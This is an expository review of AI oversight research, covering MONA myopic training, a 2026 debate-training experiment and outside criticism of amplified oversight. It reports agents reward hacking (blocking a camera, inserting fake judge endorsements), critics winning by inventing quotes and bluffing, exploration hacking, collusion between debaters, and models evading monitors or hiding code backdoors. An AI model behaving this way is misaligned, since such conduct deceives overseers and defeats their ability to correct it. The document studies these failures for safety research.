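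The third environment was a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one block into the hole, and the camera would then see it and end the episode. Each block in the hole earned a point, so an agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both into the hole. With accurate approval, the MONA agent learned to push in a single block as intended, even when the researchers started its training from a policy that always cheated. With noisier approval, it often failed at the task unless the researchers let it plan a few steps ahead, but it cheated again when they let it plan too far ahead.

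An experiment in another environment, where two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude, but the agents never consistently did, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

The loan environment also showed that the protection can easily fail. When a frozen model made the decision and its result served as approval for the summary, the agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and the hidden use of nationality returned. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had also received feedback on individual steps, so that feedback was not enough by itself.

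### The 2018 objection

Leike and colleagues thought in 2018 that myopic training might produce better-aligned agents, since many kinds of misbehaviour are rewarded only after several steps. But they expected such agents to perform worse. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training process handles credit assignment, which means working out which early actions deserve credit for a late result. With myopic training, the user has to do this and is also responsible for avoiding harmful long-term consequences. They concluded that myopic training might be enough for tasks where people can easily assign credit, or might serve as a component of a more capable method.

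MONA answers part of this objection by showing that a myopic agent can carry out long plans, even if the overseer's approval of them is somewhat inaccurate. The overseer still has to assign the credit, which looked like a drawback in 2018. Farquhar and colleagues accept this burden because it makes the agent's plans predictable, and therefore safer.

MONA still reduces performance. The researchers think it would have struggled to learn AlphaGo's move 37, because no overseer would have foreseen the move's value. Their experiments do not measure this loss, since the plans that MONA prevented in all three environments were cheats. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can still mostly detect and correct reward hacking.

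Good approval may also be difficult to provide in practice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the grid experiment with a learned approval model. In small pilot runs, the best version never cheated, but it did what the researchers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval.

A reader of the blog post asked whether the agent would learn actions that look good to the judge but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that, for a fairly weak agent, occasional mistakes should do little harm. If the agent is booking a table and the overseer wrongly approves a click on the restaurant's menu page, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. He expected such an agent to be inefficient but not useless. His reply is less reassuring for a highly capable agent, which might find arguments that mislead the overseer at every step.

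The overseer therefore has to judge single steps well, and developers have to make the steps small enough that no single one can do serious damage. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA should be combined with scalable oversight. The overseer also needs the right kind of help. If the overseer in the loan environment asked a prediction market how well a summary would score, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

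## Training a model by debate: the 2026 experiment

The experiments with untrained debaters did not show whether models rewarded for winning debates would learn to find real mistakes or to fool the judge. In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues reported an experiment in which both happened. Debate kept the judge reliable for longer than ordinary RLAIF did and made the trained model slightly better at mathematics, but only after the researchers limited how many words the critic could use.

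### Debaters trained on hidden stories

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to debate assigned answers to questions about stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, could not see the stories. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech and learned to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, whereas the only previous attempt to train debaters for oversight, in 2023, had not made judges significantly more accurate. Similar training for consultants, which argue without an opponent, produced no such gain.

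The debaters learned to quote 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' arguments also convinced a judge not used in training more reliably than the consultants' did. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned the training judge's weaknesses.

Refutation, which is central to the theory of debate, played little part. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading the evidence for both sides. Because the researchers assigned the answers, they could measure the judge's accuracy but not whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

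### One problem from start to reward

Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The researchers trained on half of them and tested on the other half. Except in one comparison run, they used the correct answers only for measurement. When it worked alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

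One debate from the later part of training went like this:

1. Alice receives a problem about three positive numbers x, y and z. The sums x/y + y/z + z/x and y/x + z/y + x/z add up to 8, and she has to find the smallest possible product of the two sums.
2. She reasons in private and then writes a solution for the others to read. She works out that the first sum cannot be below about 3.62, assumes that it can equal this limit, and arrives at a product of about 15.86.
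3. Bob also reasons in private. He then objects, in fewer than 100 words, that no three positive numbers reach the limit. He is right, and the true minimum is about 15.97.
4. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the objection, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
5. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob receives the rest. If two of the eight votes went to Alice, she would get 0.25 and Bob 0.75.

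The paper includes one of the judge's votes on this problem, which was for Bob. Learning from such rewards requires alternatives to compare, so the model writes several solutions to the same problem in about half of each training batch and several critiques of the same solution in the other half. Bob loses points for exceeding his word limit.

In a blog post about the paper, Kenton and colleagues explain that developers would keep only Alice's first answer when they deploy the model. Bob exists to make the training signal more accurate. The researchers compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth, and they accept that he may lie, provided Alice's answers are correct and aligned.

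The researchers compared debate with two other kinds of training. In the baseline, ordinary RLAIF, the judge sees only Alice's solution. In the other, a program checks Alice's final answer against the correct one. This shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect training signal.

### Measuring whether the judge still works

A rising reward can mean that Alice is solving more problems or that she is getting better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

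(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge approves. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. The result is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice answers 70 of 100 problems correctly both early and late in training:

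| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong answers approved | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.61 | 0.20 |

Alice's reward has risen by a third, although she has learned no mathematics. The judge's accuracy understates the damage, because a judge that approved every answer would still score 70%, but the correlation falls by two-thirds. The correlation would also fall if Bob persuaded the judge to reject correct answers, so it can detect hacking by either player.

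Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in this correlation during training. But the correlation could also decline because the solver has improved and its mistakes have become harder to catch. Falling accuracy alongside rising reward is much stronger evidence of hacking, and this happened in the baseline.

### Two points higher, and stable

Under debate, the correlation held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. These were the highest accuracies on problems the model had not trained on:

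| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is fragile because the gap is small and its upper end comes from a single run. If that run had peaked at 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same two-point gain would have closed about two-thirds of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but admit this is overconfident because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

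They consider the stability more important than the two points. Finding the peak in accuracy requires an answer key. Without one, a developer using the baseline would see only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, and would probably train for too long. With debate, training for too long does little harm to accuracy.

In the baseline, too much training led Alice to add remarks to her solutions approving her own work, written in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who was not present. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

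In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile one at a time during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch and answered 128. Her solution included imagined endorsements from Bob and the judge and the comment "Easy win," and the real judge agreed with her answer. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might type some older letters before it arrives.

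Slower learning may explain part of debate's stability. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and used only half of each batch to train Alice to solve problems, so any hacking would take more steps to develop even if Bob's critiques were useless. The paper describes no single-player run at the lower rate. Slower learning is a less convincing explanation for what happened later, though. Neither player showed consistent progress after about 40% of the steps when the researchers matched Alice and Bob against earlier and later versions of each other, and accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

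Other remedies failed. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the model hacked the judge faster than in the baseline. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made it decline faster. Preliminary debates with a critic that did not train did no better than the baseline, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob must learn alongside Alice. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* found, according to Kenton and colleagues, that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. That study imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the most successful. The two results may not conflict, because choosing among responses a model can already write is a limited substitute for training.

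### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

The original judge could solve many of the problems itself, so it did not depend entirely on the debate. In a further experiment, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its written evaluation to fewer than fifty words. The model then hacked the baseline judge very quickly. Debate with one critique did better, and debate in which Alice could also reply to Bob did best. With Alice's reply, training with the weakened judge reached almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary tests, Alice's reply had not helped the normal judge.

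This is encouraging for oversight, where the judge will be the weaker party, but the debates got worse. With the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accused her of misreading the problem. Alice responded using capital letters and made accusations of her own. The exchange still improved the judge's verdicts, perhaps because Alice's reply drew attention back to the mathematics.

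### When instructions and rewards conflict

The researchers also told Alice to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first she obeyed, but she sometimes revealed the instruction, as in one solution that contained the sentence "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, she stopped following the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before, both with and without Bob. The baseline still went on to hack the judge, and debate again held up better. When the researchers also told Bob to mislead a weakened judge, Alice's peak accuracy was still roughly the same, even though Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him.

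Their explanation is that it was easier to win by solving the problem correctly than by defending a wrong answer. They acknowledge that this is a fairly mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in earlier training.

Rewards also overrode good instructions. In most runs, Bob's prompt described him as an "Honest Broker" and instructed him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against Alice. Developers therefore can't rely on a prompt to keep a critic honest when attacking earns it more reward.

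### Fooling a judge is easier to generalise than mathematics

When the model trained on correct answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when it trained with a judge, but this is not necessarily an advantage. Using only 20% of the training problems widened the gap considerably for training on correct answers and only a little for the baseline. This suggests that the gap is smaller with a judge because the model can reuse tricks that work on the judge, while each new problem may need different mathematics.

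Kenton and colleagues therefore warn that if a trick works everywhere, even a small number of tasks on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to mislead judges in general. Removing most of the exploitable tasks from a training set might then help less than hoped.

### Critics that win by fooling the judge

The most serious weakness of the experiment is the critic, Bob. In preliminary runs without a word limit, his critiques became much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge tended to accept long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, because when Bob always wins, Alice's good and bad solutions earn the same reward and she can't learn from it.

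Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, with similar accuracy at each setting, but they did not make Bob honest. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and announced catastrophic flaws in bold type. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

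The limit could prevent a critic from explaining some errors. A hundred words were enough to explain that a minimum could not be reached, but they might not be enough to show that a definition on page 40 of a contract contradicts a payment clause on page 2,600. A critic that cannot explain the contradiction will lose to a draft that contains it.

Bob also has the advantage of moving second, so he can tailor his attack to Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for every possible attack. The researchers partly welcome this because it forces Alice to write solutions that withstand hostile scrutiny, but bluffing is a poor way to make her do so.

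Better critics may be hard to train even when the correct answers are known. In one experiment, Bob only had to say whether a solution was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In another, he was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict, and he improved slowly. He could apparently recognise many mistakes but not convince the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict. Either problem would limit debate, which depends on true objections being more persuasive than false ones.

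A concurrent experiment by Wells and others (2026) ran into the same problem. Kenton and colleagues report that it also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge, and that the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call a solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, after the solver's last chance to reply. The solver still became more accurate, presumably because better solutions lost less often.

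Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the set-up. The model in the other experiment could already solve most of its problems, which they believe is why the researchers limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems in their own experiment left more to learn. But their unrestricted critic failed in much the same way, so both experiments indicate that an adversarial reward alone does not produce honest criticism. The results differ on whether debate makes reward hacking better or worse, which may depend on the judge and the rules.

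### From mathematics to tasks without answers

Debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research or summarising a very long document. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* gives the usual reason for starting with checkable problems: a method that fails on them will almost certainly fail on the others. Success on them doesn't guarantee success on the others, though, and Arcadia's researchers worry that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate.

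The judge had advantages in mathematics that it would not have in other tasks. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone, and the trained model ended up only about eight percentage points ahead of it. The judge could also often check a suspicious objection by doing the calculation. A lawyer has no calculation that shows whether a 3,000-page agreement serves a client well, and in a dispute over taste or values, there may be no fact anyone can use to show that a persuasive argument is empty.

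The experiment was harder than it needed to be because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final number was correct, rather than whether her reasoning was sound. Flawed reasoning can still lead to the right number, so a judge who found a flawed step might still have had to solve the whole problem. In doubly efficient debate, by contrast, one false step decides the result. Similarly, a critic of a contract could win by showing a single contradiction, which might be easier to judge than a competition problem.

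Training never used the answer key, but the researchers had it while designing the method and could see that accuracy collapsed without word limits and stayed stable with them. On a task without known answers, developers would notice a critic that won every debate but might miss one that won slightly too often. They would also have little basis for choosing between a limit of 100 words and one of 500. Other laboratories cannot repeat the experiment exactly because the problems and the training algorithm are proprietary.

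Kenton and colleagues write in their blog post that their larger aim, beyond better answers, is to keep models from learning that the ends justify the means. A coding agent rewarded for tampering with its tests might learn this and apply it elsewhere. They hope debate could prevent this by catching such mistakes during training, but the experiment did not measure deception or tampering outside mathematics, so that hope is untested. Debate also requires both players to try to win. Models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so the training has to begin before models become misaligned.

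The researchers plan to move on to tasks without clear answers. They suggest using smaller models as the debaters and judge in training, and measuring the results with a stronger AI judge that takes no part in training. This would reveal mistakes that the stronger judge can see, but if all the models tend to fall for the same kind of argument, measured accuracy could keep rising while the work got worse.

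## Outside criticism of amplified oversight

The argument for amplified oversight has five premises:

1. AI systems can make the reasons behind an output visible to whoever judges it.
2. The rules of debate, or of a similar game, reward honesty.
3. Training actually leads models to play honestly.
4. A model that receives good feedback also behaves well where nobody gives feedback.
5. All of this remains true as AI systems become more capable.

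In *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praises Google for publishing its assumptions and reasoning but rejects most of the plan's claims about oversight. He assumes that amplified oversight will fail at some level of AI capability, and thinks its designers overestimate that level.

### Reasons that people can follow

Mowshowitz doubts that people could understand an AI system's real reasons even with access to them. Language models work largely through correlations, and he finds it crazy to think anyone could write down all the relevant ones for people to read. Shah and colleagues had already conceded that a model may be unable to put some of its reasons into words.

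A judge in a debate doesn't need the complete list, however. A lawyer can reject a contract after finding one clause that would ruin the client. Mowshowitz correctly notes that finding flaws is a much lower standard than the plan's definition, which refers to a person who understood every reason. Debate could be useful without meeting that definition, but nobody has shown how close it comes.

He also warns against training a model on what overseers learn about its internal reasoning, because the model may learn to hide that reasoning. Similarly, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training so that the AI system doesn't learn to conceal bad behaviour. But they also hope that interpretability will inform overseers, whose feedback trains the model. Researchers could measure the risk by training two similar models, one on feedback informed by interpretability and one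 on feedback without it, and comparing how much each conceals.

### Whether debate presupposes honest debaters

In an online discussion of the plan, one commenter objected that amplified oversight seemed to assume alignment in many places, for instance by giving the debaters the goal of finding the truth. Rohin Shah replied that the debaters don't need that goal. The idea is to design a game in which honesty is the winning strategy, so that a model whose only goal is to win will be honest. According to Shah, the theorems assume that the models are capable enough, not that developers can give them a particular goal.

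Shah added that many of the theorems show only that honesty is always a winning move, not that it is the only one. If a lie wins just as often, as an obfuscated argument can, training does not favour the truth. He also acknowledged that what reinforcement learning finds in practice clearly differs from equilibrium behaviour. The theorems describe equilibria, in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy, so they support the second premise and leave the third to experiments. In the 2026 training experiment, the critic learned to win by fooling the judge until the researchers limited its words.

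Shah answered the objection about the debaters but not the one about the judge. He agreed that the method assumes a judge who wants the truth, but he didn't think that was terrible. The commenter accepted this for human judges but called it a wild assumption for AI judges, which would have to decide most training debates. The plan suggests using the previous generation of AI, which developers would already have aligned, as the judge. The commenter answered that no existing model is fully aligned and that a new model would probably end up less aligned than its judge. Shah thought the new model could end up either more or less aligned, because a more capable model is better at finding the inputs on which a model would misbehave, and developers could train its successor on them. Whether errors grow or shrink from one level to the next is a long-standing open question.

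Mowshowitz adds that two evenly matched models might collude. A debater whose only goal is to win has no reason to help its opponent, so the danger comes from models that already have some other goal. Two copies of such a model might both benefit from leaving a false claim unchallenged. Shah and colleagues require safety arguments based on supervision to hold even if the AI monitor is misaligned and chooses not to report what it sees. Debate training has no equivalent protection if both debaters would rather deceive the judge than win.

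### Good feedback and new situations

Mowshowitz describes amplified oversight as a plan to detect misalignment, not to produce alignment. Developers would train away any misalignment they found and hope the model had become aligned. But the model might only have learned to look aligned in the cases overseers check.

Shah and colleagues concede the central point, writing that a model with a good oversight signal "may still behave poorly outside of the training distribution". They assign this problem to robust training, but admit it is unclear how developers could show that training had covered enough of the situations a model will meet. On this problem, the two sides disagree only about whether broader training can solve it. Mowshowitz considers it mostly unsolvable. He also doubts the plan's second line of defence, monitoring after deployment, because a judge that missed bad behaviour in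 training will probably miss it then too. Shah and colleagues would ideally use a monitor whose mistakes are unrelated to those in the training signal, but Mowshowitz expects such a monitor to be very hard to build.

The commenter who had questioned the debaters' honesty raised a broader version of this objection, calling amplified oversight RLHF with extra steps. The commenter argued that RLHF only hides problems, because users can still talk models into producing forbidden material. Shah answered that RLHF does work at present. There is evidence for both views, since today's models usually do what users ask but can still be tricked. The two disagree about what this implies for systems that pursue long tasks and search for unusual ways to succeed.

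### How oversight fares as the gap widens

The study of overseer chains by Engels and colleagues puts numbers on the fifth premise. These are their estimates for all four games, again with a gap of 400 rating points between the first overseer and the final model:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true answer after two models have argued | 51.7% |
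| Mafia | Identify the secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap grows. Debate appears far ahead, but its result is barely better than guessing.

The trends within the games are more encouraging for debate. On three of four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. One would expect this if improvements on the two sides cancel out. In the code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. All these models deceived because the researchers told them to, so the results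 may not carry over to a model with its own reasons to deceive.

The fifth premise also depends on capabilities growing without large jumps. Mowshowitz called this assumption "scary as all hell" and cited GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as relatively abrupt advances. The paper's team replied that the approach should handle larger jumps than these, and that releases that look sudden to users can look gradual to developers, but conceded that the assumption could be wrong.

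Mowshowitz's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that behaviour can change suddenly once a new strategy becomes feasible, even if capabilities grow gradually. Shah accepts a similar point. He told Wiblin that he expects capabilities to progress smoothly, but that a model's tendency to do bad things could change considerably between versions, because small changes late in training can have large effects. A safety argument that relies on this tendency therefore needs new tests for each model.

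### What a safety case based on debate would need

Even a sound debate protocol would be only part of an argument that a system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the rest. All four authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and one was Geoffrey Irving. Their example is a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. To argue that this is safe, they would have to defend four claims:

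1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small during use.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a model does exploration hacking, avoiding a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a debater might never try a strong counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back.

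The second claim requires a protocol that can handle obfuscated arguments, and conclusions that hold despite small errors in the supporting steps. It also requires human judges, and the models that imitate them, to make few systematic mistakes. Some truths, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail, may be impossible to defend step by step. The prover-estimator protocol, which the sketch uses as its example, lacks cross-examination, so a dishonest debater could exploit ambiguous words.

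To support the third claim, developers would subject every answer and action to debate during use and retrain the system at regular intervals. The fourth depends on how the remaining errors are distributed. As an invented example, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. The average run would contain one bad action. If bad actions were independent, about one run in nine million would contain ten or more. But an agent could have the same average by taking no bad actions in nine runs and ten in the tenth. Buhl and colleagues recognise that an agent might coordinate the errors that debate can't catch. Resetting the data centre makes this harder, though copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

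They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also covers only low-stakes settings, where a disaster would require many bad actions, and they expect the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not meet this condition. They think the argument might still cover early systems that do alignment research under careful conditions.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. AI researchers have tended to use a safety case to justify a system after building it, while engineers in safety-critical industries use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because it specifies how developers should train, contain and retrain the agent.

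### Whether the 2025 document is a plan

Mowshowitz reads the plan as bootstrapping, in which more capable future AI systems do our "alignment homework". Shah disputed this description in another online discussion, comparing the use of AI for alignment research to hiring people. Hiring gets more work done, and some new staff may produce work that only looks good, but he said it would be misleading to call hiring his safety plan. Some critics argue that the plan comes down to automated research because nothing else in the document could work on powerful AI. Shah answered that the critics believe this but Google DeepMind does not.

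One participant extended the comparison to ten thousand copies of an employee who thinks fifty times faster than everyone else. If these employees were untrustworthy and took over hiring, they could fill the organisation with others like themselves. Shah replied that human employees also flatter and mislead their managers, and that developers have many more ways to control AI than employers have to control staff. But he agreed that the evidence so far should not make anyone much less worried about scheming, because current systems are still not that capable.

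Another participant asked for a plan for misaligned superintelligence. The 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues focused on AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and left "novel risks from superintelligence" to later work. Shah recalled that this phrase meant risks other than misalignment. He thought the paper's defences against misalignment could scale to superintelligence, but expected surprises. His approach is to forecast risks for some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. The participant objected that the Apollo and Manhattan projects had early lists of core problems and plausible solutions. Shah replied that the 2025 paper is a plan by that standard.

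The paper offers "a roadmap rather than a solution", so much of this dispute is about the word "plan". Shah also has a reason for avoiding firm commitments. He told Wiblin that two or three years earlier, researchers liked adding more writing about alignment to training data, but many would now remove such writing, partly because it could teach a misaligned model which safeguards to evade. Revising a plan works only if developers notice a mistake while they can still correct it, so the dispute again depends on how suddenly AI could become dangerous.

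Some readers also doubted whether the company would follow any safety plan that conflicted with building more capable models, a doubt that better technical arguments cannot settle. Shah said that Google DeepMind does care about safety, but advised outsiders to think of AI companies as "apathetic" because they can make only a few safety changes at a time.

### Oversight research as capabilities research

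*What just happened?*, an August 2026 essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, accuses alignment researchers of helping to build the capable systems they were supposed to make safe. They justified work on RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight, but according to the essay the next step mostly never came. In 2020, Irving and a colleague at DeepMind began work on Gopher, the company's first large language model, and Irving then led the work on Sparrow. The essay calls Sparrow important for the development of Gemini and quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying that a real chatbot needed RLHF.

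The author expects this to happen again. Oversight methods may soon be good enough to improve current models by grading tasks without answer keys, but not good enough to supervise much more capable models. The 2026 debate experiment gives this prediction some support, because one of its main results was higher accuracy on competition mathematics.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has argued that avoiding RLHF would have led to faster and more abrupt progress later, once people realised what models could do. The essay objects that researchers have used this kind of argument to defend speeding up almost every input to AI. Irving has written that safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing this work anyway were correct in many cases, but they left him uneasy.

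Shah told Wiblin that practical alignment research looks very similar to capabilities research, which he sees as a reason to expect AI to accelerate both, so the overlap is not in serious dispute. Whether the overlap did more harm than good depends on how quickly AI would have advanced without it, which the essay leaves open. The overlap also does not show that amplified oversight fails, since a method could make AI both safer and more capable.

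### Which objections evidence could settle

Several of these objections lead to experiments that researchers could run now. Mowshowitz suggests asking people who have never learned to program to evaluate code with only AI help. If they failed, that would count heavily against the hope that people can oversee superhuman systems. Elasky and colleagues propose checking, before relying on debate, that the critic and the judge meet the two conditions under which it helped in their experiment. Researchers could also train models to hold back during debates, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, and see whether the proposed tests expose them.

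The commenter who questioned the debaters' honesty said that no study of current systems could show that debate would keep working for far more capable ones. Shah agrees that a method tested on AI that cannot take over will at some point have to work on AI that can. He expects the gap between the two to be much smaller than the gap between Gemini 3 and superintelligence, because developers can keep testing and improving their methods along the way. Mowshowitz thinks that AI behaviour is likely to change abruptly once new strategies become feasible, and that tests on weaker systems might give no warning.
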